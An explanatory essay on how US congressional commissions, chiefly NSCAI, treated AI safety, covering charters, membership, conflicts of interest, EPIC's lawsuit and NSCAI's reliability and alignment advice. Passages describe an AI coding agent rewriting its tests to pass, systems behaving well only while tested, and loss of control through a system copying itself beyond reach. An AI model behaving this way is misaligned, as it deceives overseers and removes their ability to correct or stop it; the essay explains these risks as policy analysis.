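# AI safety in the recommendations of US congressional technology commissions

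## What congressional commissions are and what they can mean by AI safety

A congressional commission is an advisory body that the US Congress creates by law to study a problem and recommend what to do. Its members are usually outside experts and former officials, sometimes with a few sitting legislators, and its main product is a report. Congress has set up commissions on the September 11 attacks, military base closures and the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2018 it has also used them for artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. These commissions have given Congress a lot of advice about staying ahead of China, and some about making AI safe. How much of their advice concerns safety depends heavily on how broadly one defines the term.

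No law defines "congressional commission". The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, applies five tests in *Congressional Commissions* (2026): Congress establishes the body, the body is temporary, it only advises (or commemorates something), members of Congress help appoint it, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress created 174 commissions between 1989 and 2025. Each has a charter, the section of law that sets its task, members, budget and end date.

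Congress tends to create a commission when its own committees are badly placed to handle a subject. Legislators may lack the expertise, or the subject may fall under several committees, as AI does. A bipartisan panel can also work out compromises away from daily political fights, and well-known commissioners can draw more press than a committee hearing would. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service call commissions a form of blame avoidance, because legislators can take credit for addressing a controversial topic without taking a position on it, and can then ignore the report. The creation of an AI commission is therefore weak evidence that Congress intends to do anything about AI.

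A commission cannot pass a law or issue a regulation, and most cannot compel anyone to provide documents or testimony. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, found only 12 commissions since 1989 with the power to issue subpoenas. The commission on cyber strategy described below had this power, but the commissions on AI and on biotechnology did not, so they could only ask companies for internal test results. Very occasionally, Congress arranges in advance for a commission's recommendations to take effect without a further vote. In the base-closure rounds, a commission's list took effect once the president had approved it, unless Congress rejected the entire list. The bodies that have advised on AI have no similar arrangement.

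### The five bodies

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the best known. Congress created it in the fiscal 2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense bill, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its 15 commissioners began work in spring 2019 and sent Congress recommendations as they went because they thought AI was moving too fast for a single report at the end. The final report came out in March 2021, and the commission closed that October.

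The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is much older and is a standing body. Congress created it in October 2000 to report every year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. It covers AI as part of that subject. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, 2026, has a chapter on China's bid to control the "AI stack", the layers of technology from chips to trained models.

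The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was created by the same 2018 act as NSCAI. It started in April 2019, and in March 2020 it published 82 recommendations on defending the country against major cyberattacks. It is named after a strategy exercise that President Eisenhower convened in 1953.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, and its charter allows it to continue for 18 months after its final report. Four of its 12 members are sitting members of Congress. On April 8, 2025, it issued 49 recommendations, which the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) summarizes. The commission also examined how AI and biotechnology are converging.

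The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a borderline case. Congress required it in a 2020 statute and chose its topics, which range from US competitiveness to accountability and legal rights. But the Secretary of Commerce sets it up, and it advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page updated in July 2026, shows no scheduled meetings. The committee still formally exists, and the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees* lists it without the "terminated" label now attached to many other entries.

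The Congressional Research Service's catalog of commissions includes NSCAI, the Solarium Commission and NSCEB. It leaves out NAIAC. It also leaves out the USCC, presumably because the USCC has no end date.

The press often confuses commissions with congressional task forces, which consist of members of Congress and work inside it. One example is the bipartisan House task force on AI, which reported in December 2024. A task force's report shows what some legislators think, while a commission's report is advice that legislators may or may not want. Private projects are also distinct from commissions. CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission* recounts that the Solarium Commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a nonprofit with a smaller staff. That project, CSC 2.0, publishes a useful yearly scorecard of the commission's recommendations, but it also advocates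 for the recommendations it grades.

### From recommendation to law

Congress cannot vote on a commission's recommendation until someone turns it into bill language. NSCAI supplied draft legislative text with its final report, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff wrote 54 legislative proposals. Mark Montgomery, the Solarium Commission's executive director, told Baksh (2020), in *Coming Cyber Commission Report Loaded with 75 Ways to Improve Security*, that the four members of Congress on the commission could then take the text to their own committees. It is not entirely clear whether the commissioners endorsed the Solarium drafts. Montgomery wrote in his letter introducing the commission's *Legislative Proposals* that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved them, but the press release published with them called them the commissioners' consensus.

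The text then needs a sponsor, since only a member of Congress can introduce a bill or offer an amendment. The best sponsor sits on the committee that will write the bill. James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, was a Solarium commissioner and served on the House Armed Services Committee. The trade magazine FCW (2020) credited him with a part in at least 16 submissions that drew on the Solarium Commission's work. The House Armed Services Committee's *En Bloc #1* (2020), a list of amendments for a single combined vote, also lists "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" under his name.

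The usual vehicle is the NDAA because it reliably passes. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row with an enacted defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the NDAA. The House and Senate armed services committees each hold hearings and write a version of the bill. They vote on amendments at meetings called markups, first in subcommittee and then in full committee, and each chamber can add more amendments on the floor.

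This route makes it easier to turn advice about military AI into law than advice about civilian AI, whatever the merits of either. At the House markup, an amendment that touches another committee's jurisdiction typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. A testing rule for commercial AI developers would probably need such a letter, but a rule for the Pentagon's own AI systems would not, because those systems already fall under the armed services committees.

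A small case from 2020 shows how fast the route can be. On June 4, members of both chambers introduced a bill for a task force of experts to plan a national cloud computing resource for AI researchers. NSCAI's chair and vice chair called it "an essential first step" in a statement reproduced by the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020) reported that by July 1 the proposal was part of the House committee's NDAA, inside a larger amendment on AI. It became law with the rest of the NDAA on January 1, 2021, seven months after the bill was introduced, although it only set up a group to advise on a plan. Agency action followed by June, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Recent Executive Branch Action Focused on Furthering Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2021).

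The House and the Senate must approve identical text before the NDAA can go to the president. Negotiators, mainly from the two armed services committees, settle the differences, traditionally in a conference committee, and neither chamber can amend the resulting conference report. The bill's wording can change considerably before it becomes law. An earlier version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The final law orders a committee of senior defense officials to plan for AGI but, as Kraus points out, doesn't define the term.

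Even a signed NDAA only authorizes spending, and Congress has to supply the money in a separate appropriations act. An agency then has to do the work, and it may have other priorities. The fiscal 2026 NDAA directs the Defense Department to assess its major AI systems for security, test results and compliance with ethical principles, but the department wrote in its own AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus suspects that the assessments will focus less on safety than the statute's wording suggests, which seems a fair guess.

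Agencies can also undo recommendations they have carried out. The Solarium Commission wanted a stronger Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, an office that pulled together intelligence on cyberattacks. The Biden administration reestablished the center in fiscal 2022. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced its shutdown, according to the CSC 2.0 scorecard, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma 2025).

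For this reason, "enacted" and "implemented" need to be distinguished. A recommendation is enacted once it is in a statute, even if no one has funded it or carried it out. The definition of "implemented" depends on who is counting. Ma counts a recommendation as implemented after a passed law, an executive order or "other definitive action", but stops counting it if the government backs out.

### Four meanings of safety

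Officials use the terms "safe AI" and "responsible AI" for largely unrelated concerns. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, has explained "responsible AI" in terms of truthful systems and secure use, which leaves out most of what an AI safety researcher would want the phrase to cover. Four meanings matter for understanding the commissions' recommendations.

A system is reliable if it works as intended and fails only in known, limited ways. Suppose the Army buys software that learned from trucks in the desert to predict when trucks need repair. In arctic cold, it may miss faults that any mechanic would catch. The obvious remedy is testing before purchase. A national security commission can easily recommend this because reliability also makes weapons more effective, so safety doesn't conflict with winning.

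Misuse is harm that people do with AI, and it can happen even when the system works correctly. A terrorist group might use a model to help make a virus more contagious. NSCEB had this kind of danger in mind when it urged international standards to prevent the misuse of biotechnology, "whether deliberate or accidental". By including accidental misuse, NSCEB extended the term to laboratory accidents.

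Military escalation means that a conflict starts or grows because machines act faster than commanders can follow. Two navies' unmanned boats might each classify the other's evasive turn as an attack and open fire. Both boats could be working as designed, so better testing of either one would not fix the problem. Rules about human approval or an agreement with the rival might fix it, although such an agreement is awkward to propose in a report about beating that rival.

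Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. If a programmer tells an AI agent to make some code pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests, that is a small failure of alignment. Loss of control is a large one, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers they cannot reach. Most of the research field known as AI safety grew up around this worry. It is also the worry over which advice to move faster and advice to be careful are most likely to conflict. Catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or comparable damage, could come from misuse, an accident or loss of control.

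The number of safety provisions counted in a law can depend heavily on which meaning of AI safety is used. Kraus's discussion of safety, security and oversight in the fiscal 2026 NDAA covers eight numbered sections on AI. Five deal with testing, tracking or securing the AI systems that the military and intelligence agencies use. One gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons. Another has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, which could just as well count as competition with China. The remaining section concerns the committee on AGI, whose job includes tracking adversaries' progress as well as planning for risks. All eight count as safety provisions under the broadest meaning, but at most one does if safety means only alignment and loss of control.

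## Evidence from charters, membership and ethics records

When Congress wrote NSCAI's charter in 2018, it named only one of the four meanings of safety, military escalation. The commission's main task was to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security and defense. The charter then listed ten subjects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties nonprofit, later sued the commission, and EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) contains the full list.

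The first five subjects are mostly about getting or staying ahead: US competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, international trends (including foreign investment in AI), more research, and recruiting talent. Sixth, Congress asked for a review of the risks of US and foreign advances in military AI, including the laws of war and "escalation dynamics". The next two subjects are the ethics of future defense uses and data standards. The last two are broad. One is the evolution of AI and an "appropriate mechanism for managing such technology", and the other is anything else relevant to the common defense.

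The list doesn't include the word "safety". Military risk would cover an AI system that fails in battle and an enemy's use of AI. A terrorist's use of AI fits less well, and loss of control could only really fall under the two broad items at the end. Still, Davis Wright Tremaine noted in August 2018 that the act's definition of AI was apparently meant to capture AGI as well as narrower systems. Congress allowed NSCAI to examine loss of control but didn't ask it to, which is unsurprising for a law passed four years before ChatGPT.

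According to EPIC, the commissioners divided their work among four working groups. One looked at speeding up research, one at how the government could adopt AI "at speed and scale", one at the workforce, and one at global competitiveness, alliances and international norms. Responsible and ethical use did not have its own working group, but was one of three "special projects" that cut across the groups, alongside data and public-private partnerships.

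### Safety in the other charters

Of the five charters, only NAIAC's mentions the safety of AI by name. Congress gave the committee 13 subjects, listed in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. One is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Another is whether the National AI Initiative, the federal program that coordinates AI research, adequately addresses "ethical, legal, safety, security, and other appropriate societal issues". This is a fairly modest request, because safety is one word in a list and Congress asked how well a government program handles it, not how dangerous AI might become. US competitiveness is the first subject on this list too.

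The Solarium Commission's task was about preventing harm, though from human attackers. Congress largely reused the NSCAI model for NSCEB, with competitiveness near the top and separate items on military risk and ethics. The USCC's charter contains the word "safety", but in an item about food, drugs and other products imported from China.

Charters are good evidence of what Congress wanted when it created a commission, but weaker evidence of what the commission later did, because nearly all charters include a catch-all item and commissioners decide how much effort each subject gets. The USCC's charter, for example, long predates its work on AI.

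### Who sat on NSCAI

Members of Congress chose 12 of NSCAI's 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense chose two, and the secretary of commerce chose one. The chair and the senior minority member of six congressional committees each had one pick, so Republicans and Democrats had six apiece. According to NSCAI's published list of nominations, Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who became NSCAI's chair. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, nominated the vice chair, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

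All six committees deal with the armed services, intelligence or commerce. The judiciary committees, which handle much of the law on civil liberties, could not nominate anyone. This may have mattered as much as anything in the list of subjects, because legislators tend to nominate people they know from their committee work.

The table sorts the commissioners by background, using the jobs that EPIC listed in 2019. Some commissioners would fit in more than one row.

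| Background | Commissioners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Eric Schmidt (chair; formerly Google), Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Andrew Moore (Google) | 5 |
| Research institutes and universities | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International) | 4 |
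| Former federal officials | Robert Work (vice chair; Defense Department), Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission), Jason Matheny (intelligence), Katharina McFarland (Defense Department) | 4 |
| Technology investment | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners) | 2 |

None of the 15 worked mainly on AI safety or came from a civil liberties group. Matheny probably came closest on safety. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied catastrophic risks, and in 2007 he published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction. By 2019 he was running a policy research center at Georgetown University. Clyburn had a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, a major funder of civil rights work, but her career had been in communications regulation.

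Doubleday (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI approves final report*, described the membership as "largely composed of technology executives", which overstates it a little. Current and former executives of the big technology companies held five seats, or seven counting the two investors, and so lacked a majority. But one of them chaired the commission, and four of the five still worked for companies that sell computing services to the government.

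A roster shows who could speak up in a commission's discussions. If no member studies how AI systems come to pursue the wrong goals, the subject comes up only if a member with other priorities, a staff member or an outside witness raises it. A roster can't explain why a report came out as it did, particularly when the commissioners worked by consensus, as NSCAI's did. For example, NSCAI had no member from a civil liberties group, but EPIC credits its final report with urging several safeguards on government use of AI, including risk assessments and an independent auditor.

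Safety specialists could also submit written comments. In October 2020 the Future of Life Institute (2020), which works on reducing extreme risks from technology, sent NSCAI a comment together with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. They advised the commission to weigh the pursuit of military advantage against the dangers of arms races, unintended escalation, weapons proliferation, accidents and malicious use by non-state groups. They also recommended talks with countries that are not US allies. The commission had this advice five months before its final report, but the filing doesn't prove that anyone there read it.

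### Who sat on the other bodies

The four party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of the USCC's 12 commissioners. Most commissioners have been former officials, former congressional staff, or specialists on China, trade or defense. Such a group is suited to judging Chinese industrial policy but is unlikely to include a machine learning researcher.

The Solarium Commission had 14 members: four sitting legislators, four senior executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher co-chaired it. The members from outside government knew cybersecurity, intelligence and infrastructure (one ran a large electric utility), and several had spent careers preventing catastrophic attacks.

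NSCEB's members were four legislators and experts in biology, defense and intelligence. Eric Schmidt also served on this commission, so he contributed to Congress's main outside advice on both AI and biotechnology.

NAIAC is the exception. The law requires the secretary of commerce to seek a broad range of members, "including civil rights and disability rights organizations". The first roster, from 2022, included Janet Haven of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety; and people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NAIAC had the broadest membership of these bodies and was the only one whose members Congress did not choose, but it must report to ten congressional committees, including both judiciary committees.

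### The dispute over conflicts of interest

The best-known criticism of NSCAI's membership was financial. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) pointed out that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defense contracts and stood to profit from the recommendations that their current or former executives helped write. For example, the national research cloud that Schmidt and Work endorsed in 2020 would need a supplier, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing.

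Schmidt attracted the most scrutiny. Congress had made the commissioners federal employees for the life of the commission, and they filed financial disclosures. Schmidt's was 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners according to Winters, and the government withheld all of it when EPIC requested it. Critics had to piece together Schmidt's interests from other sources. Winters lists an early investment in Rebellion Defense, a military AI contractor, a stake in Abacus.AI, and 20% of the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The list also includes posts with no obvious bearing on defense AI, such as chairing a commission on New York's recovery from COVID-19, so the list's length is not a good measure of the conflict.

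CNBC looked at the same question in an October 2022 investigation, which Newsio republished. CNBC found that Schmidt had invested in Beacon, a start-up using AI in freight logistics, five months after his appointment, but found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. It also noted that the commission was by design a group of outside advisers from industry.

This is a fair defense of Schmidt's conduct, but it doesn't settle whether the advice was slanted. Congress wanted people who understood the technology, and in 2018 many of them worked for companies that sold it. Such people have a financial reason to favor more spending and faster adoption. Their interest in safety measures is mixed, because better testing can reassure a government buyer but binding limits on what AI may do would shrink the market. EPIC objected mainly that the final report proposed no binding limits for Congress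 to enact. One would expect that omission if the commissioners' interests had shaped the report, but defense experts with no investments could easily have reached the same view.

VentureBeat reported that two commissioners, Moore and Horvitz, abstained on chapters 2 and 11 of the commission's final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. The commission approved the report on March 1, 2021, and its press release, which appears in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021), called the vote unanimous. Both accounts can be true, because an abstention isn't a vote against.

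Chapter 2 dealt with the Pentagon's digital foundations and chapter 11 with speeding up AI research, so both covered things that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell. But VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and told the meeting that he hoped Congress would deeply consider the report. Abstaining at the final vote is also a weak safeguard, since the commissioners had by then been discussing the recommendations for two years. It would be a stronger one if Moore and Horvitz had also stayed out of drafting those chapters, but the vote alone doesn't show whether they did.

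### EPIC's lawsuit over secret meetings

For more than a year outsiders had little chance to check any of this, because NSCAI met in private. EPIC wrote to the commissioners in February 2019 asking for public hearings. The commission held its first full meeting on March 11 without advance notice and announced it in a press release the next day. By September it had held at least 13 meetings and heard more than 100 briefings, all in private. Its first report to Congress was four pages long and arrived more than five months late. In July, Schmidt and Work did invite papers on five set questions, but they published the invitation in *War on the Rocks*, a national security site that described itself as by and for insiders.

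EPIC sued on September 27, 2019, relying mainly on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request.

Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington refused to grant EPIC an immediate order in October, finding that it had not shown irreparable harm. But on December 3 he ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to NSCAI. The act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to describe the commission. The government had urged McFadden not to read the act literally, which he likened to "a stranger offering candy to a child". EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quoted this comparison.

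The government then argued that a body covered by one of the two laws could not be covered by the other. McFadden rejected that argument as well in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* of June 1, 2020. He saw the two duties as complementary because one concerns existing records and the other future meetings. EPIC lost on a smaller point, its separate claim under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law covers only bodies with substantial authority of their own, such as the power to make binding decisions, and McFadden found that NSCAI did not qualify.

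The rulings changed how the commission worked. On July 20, 2020, it held its first live-streamed meeting, at which the commissioners unanimously approved all 35 recommendations before them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The unanimity suggests that they had settled most of their differences beforehand. The preface to the NSCAI's final report lists five public sessions totaling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages of released records and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. It presents transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles but does not mention the lawsuit.

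EPIC received records in batches from January 2020 and posted them online. The April 2020 batch gave the public its first look at the closed working groups. Other batches contained emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore, and an exchange about a footnote that criticized Europe's main privacy law. One report on Chinese surveillance noted its "draconian" consequences but also called mass surveillance "a killer application" for AI. A presentation from outside the commission recommended using AI to screen job applicants.

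These records are better evidence than a roster because they include what the commissioners read and some of what they wrote to each other. But EPIC is a privacy group, and its summaries mostly cover surveillance and personal data. The item that sounds closest to catastrophic risk is a presentation titled "Artificial Intelligence and Threats" by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and EPIC gives only its title. The lack of any mention of alignment or loss of control in EPIC's summaries therefore doesn't show that the working groups never discussed them, and checking would require reading the records themselves. The two sides settled in July 2021, as Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported, three months before the commission closed.

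### The private successor

Within days of NSCAI's closing in October 2021, Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organization to continue its work. NSCAI's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, ran the new group, and Work also joined. The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation funded it. Winters calls SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission", which seems accurate of its leadership. But the two open-government laws that EPIC had used against NSCAI apply to government bodies, so they give outsiders no right to SCSP's records or meetings.

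SCSP has no official standing, but its leaders kept their access to government. Bajraktari became one of NAIAC's first members in 2022, and Schmidt later joined NSCEB. SCSP was skeptical of regulation at first. Winters cites an early SCSP blog post that attributed protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

Schmidt took the dangers more seriously in his later writing. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They warned that states racing to build AI far beyond human ability could lose control of it, and that terrorists could use advanced AI to make biological weapons. They also opposed a crash government program to build superintelligent AI first, because they expected rivals to try to sabotage it. The paper gives their own views,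 not SCSP's, and one of its three main parts is still about competitiveness.

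## Evidence from the text of the NSCAI reports

NSCAI's reports to Congress contain very little about losing control of AI, the danger Schmidt later wrote about. Most of the commission's safety advice is about the reliability of AI systems the government would use, and much of the rest is about military escalation. Alignment comes up in an appendix for the people who build and buy those systems, and in a short passage on AGI.

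### The documents and the spending requests

The commission's interim report came out in November 2019. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that the commissioners had agreed on seven principles, including that adopting AI for defense and security is "an urgent national imperative". They denied glorifying AI-enabled warfare, but thought the choices of US rivals obliged the country to look at AI "through a military lens".

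In 2020 the commission sent Congress recommendations every quarter. The July batch included the "Key Considerations", a guide to responsible AI that later became an appendix to the final report. NSCAI combined its third-quarter recommendations with another interim report, and this volume has a part called "Marshal Global AI Cooperation & Ethics" that is about 60 pages long with its annexes. In the opening letter, however, the chairs emphasized an "AI-charged technology competition" that mixed economic rivalry, great-power rivalry and a contest between political systems.

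NSCAI's *The Final Report* (March 2021) is 756 pages long. Its 16 chapters are divided equally between two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". Almost every chapter has a companion "Blueprint for Action" that gives the government more detailed steps, and the appendices include a table of funding requests.

Much of the first half is about subjects other than safety. Three of its eight chapters urge the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and another is about hiring technologists. Most of the safety advice is in chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, and chapter 7, on reliability. Chapter 8 deals with privacy and civil rights, where the commission wanted more public transparency about the government's use of AI and a way for people harmed by it to seek redress.

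The big spending requests are for competitiveness. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion, "a modest down payment", to expand federal AI research and about $35 billion to revive US chip manufacturing. They expected the total to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years, and compared it with the $10 billion (about $96 billion in 2021 money) that Congress committed to interstate highways in 1956.

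In the executive summary, NSCAI proposed doubling non-defense spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies about $1 billion in 2021. The commission also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, a digital service academy, easier immigration for skilled workers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a later Transformer article, also lists a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending among the commission's proposals.

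The executive summary also includes a request for research on AI security, but without a dollar figure. Someone who read only the summary would know how much the commission wanted to spend on AI research in general, but not how much of that should go toward making AI reliable.

### Reliability as a condition of speed

The commission began chapter 7 with a practical argument, which it repeated in its own summary, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. If AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably in ways that do real damage, then "leaders will not adopt them", and operators, Congress and the public will turn against them. In the commission's view, the government needs AI soon, so it has to make AI reliable enough to be adopted quickly.

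The same thinking appears in NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), which quotes the basketball coach John Wooden's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry". But the draft also warns that putting off adoption would "push all of the risk onto the next generation".

This was a shrewd way to address the Pentagon, because it gives even an official who cares only about fielding AI quickly a reason to pay for testing. But the argument covers only failures that users notice in time. Operators will soon stop trusting a targeting aid that mislabels one truck in ten, but they will keep trusting a system that works well for years until the one time it fails disastrously. The same goes for a system that behaves well only while people are testing it, which is one of the main worries in alignment research.

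The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. On that reading, operators' trust in a system isn't enough unless they have good grounds for it. But the commission left it to the officials in charge of each system to decide how much confidence is enough in given circumstances.

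NSCAI's own chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, also gives a reason to doubt the argument. It warns that military competition could pressure states to "rapidly field new and untested systems". If that is right, leaders do sometimes adopt unreliable AI. The commissioners were most worried about Russia and China, but the United States would face the same pressure.

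The advice in chapter 7 falls into five areas. On robustness, NSCAI described existing systems as brittle near the limits of their abilities and noted that those limits are hard to predict. For example, a system that predicts repairs for Army trucks might fail elsewhere if it was trained only on trucks in the desert. The commission wanted more federal funding for research on security, robustness, and interpretability, the study of how a system arrives at its outputs, so that users could tell whether a system is operating as intended. The same research could help alignment researchers, who want interpretability because good behavior alone doesn't reveal what goal a system is pursuing.

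The commission also expected some failures despite precautions, and asked agencies to design for them. Each component should check the data it receives and the data it passes on. A monitor should watch for anomalies, and it needs protection because an enemy could tamper with it or spy through it.

The commission was separately concerned about people who work with machines. They trust AI too much in some settings and too little in others, and a tired operator with too many alerts may do both in one shift. The commission proposed a long-running program at the national security research laboratories to measure how well people and AI perform together and to study when one should hand control to the other.

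The commission said bluntly that the testing methods used for older equipment do not give enough assurance for AI. It asked the Defense Department to make testing continuous and to build new test ranges, including virtual ones. It asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish standards, metrics and tools for judging AI models, and to keep updating them. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but companies use them, so this recommendation had the best chance of influencing AI outside government.

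The commission found that only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI. In other national security agencies, employees typically did the job part-time and as volunteers. The commission recommended a full-time, senior official in every agency critical to national security and in every branch of the armed services, plus a standing group of experts in the National AI Initiative Office to advise them.

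The last area, accountability, comes closest to binding rules. Agencies had told the commission that they struggled to see what their own systems were doing, and vendors wanted to know what records their products had to keep. The commission recommended auditing and reporting requirements, a review process for the most sensitive or high-risk systems, a way for individuals to report irresponsible development, and appeals for people affected by an AI system's actions. One aim was to let the government catch critical flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters".

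Nearly all of this applies to AI that the government builds, buys or uses. Chapter 7 would have placed no new duties on a company training a large model to sell to the public. The commissioners knew about such models. The final text of *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, NSCAI's section on the state of the technology, cites the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a breakthrough that few people would have predicted five years earlier. But the commissioners' task was national security, and they treated reliability mainly as a problem for the government as a customer.

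### What the commission meant by "aligning"

The "Key Considerations" came from the commission's group on ethics and responsible AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired the group, whose other commissioners were Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths. The commission issued a version of the guide in July 2020 and included an updated one in its final report. In April 2021, Horvitz, Young and colleagues published a longer version under their own names, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, and described its ideas as instrumental to chapters 7 and 8 of the final report.

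The word "aligning" is prominent in the July 2020 version of NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The commission called its practices a "paradigm for aligning" both how agencies develop AI and how the finished systems behave with the agencies' goals and values. The first of the five sections is titled "Aligning Systems and Uses with American Values and the Rule of Law".

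The values are mostly legal, such as due process, privacy, equal protection and the laws of war. The section's worked example is software that helps the military identify service members who may soon be unfit to serve. Such software could treat some groups unfairly, or repeat old biases in promotion decisions. The only research need the commission spelled out in this section was protecting personal data. An agency could follow all of this advice and still not know how to keep a very capable system from pursuing the wrong goal, although few people in government were asking about that in 2020.

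In the more technical parts of the guide, the commission wanted developers to build values into a system's objective, the mathematical statement of the system's goal. It also wanted them to write down the trade-offs in that objective, such as how many false alarms they accept in order to miss fewer real threats, and to set limits on "disallowed outcomes".

The section on engineering briefly describes how objectives go wrong. One example is reward hacking, where a system earns its programmed reward in a way its designers did not intend, as the coding agent in the earlier example did when it rewrote its tests. Another is a badly specified objective, which the commission compared to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. The comparison is apt, and perhaps goes further than the commission intended, because the apprentice's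 real problem is losing control of the broom. The commission added that systems that are safe separately can fail when they interact, including with an adversary's systems.

These are standard topics in alignment research, so the commission clearly knew about the basic problem. It recommended careful engineering, in which agencies would keep up with research on such failures, test systems under realistic conditions, and set up red teams, groups that try to make a system fail before someone else does. These measures would help with the systems of 2020, but less with a system capable enough to recognize a test. The parts of the guide on values and engineering contain no plan for that case.

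The commission recommended that, at a minimum, seven departments and agencies adopt the guide, including the Defense Department, the FBI and the Department of Health and Human Services, which has a role in public health emergencies. It wanted the same standards to apply to software that agencies buy from companies. But it also wanted each agency to be free to write its own policies, which made the guide easier to accept but also to dilute. Horvitz and colleagues described their recommended practices as "a floor, rather than a ceiling".

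### The passage on AGI

The commission discussed AGI in its section on the state of the technology, which comes before the 16 chapters. The passage changed between the draft and the final report.

In the January draft, NSCAI explained that existing AI had narrow skills, while people can apply what they learn in one task to another. It expected more general AI to have an enormous impact on the economy, society and security. The commission judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought that the United States "should not shy away" from studying and working toward such systems. In this passage, it encouraged the pursuit of AGI without mentioning how to keep it aligned. Its confident timeline is also hard to reconcile with its warning a few pages earlier that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult".

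The final version went further, according to Jon Rodriguez, who commented on the report by email soon after it came out. He pointed to page 36, where the commission acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which aims to get AI systems to act on human values. To his knowledge, this was one of the first times a leading government had called for such research.

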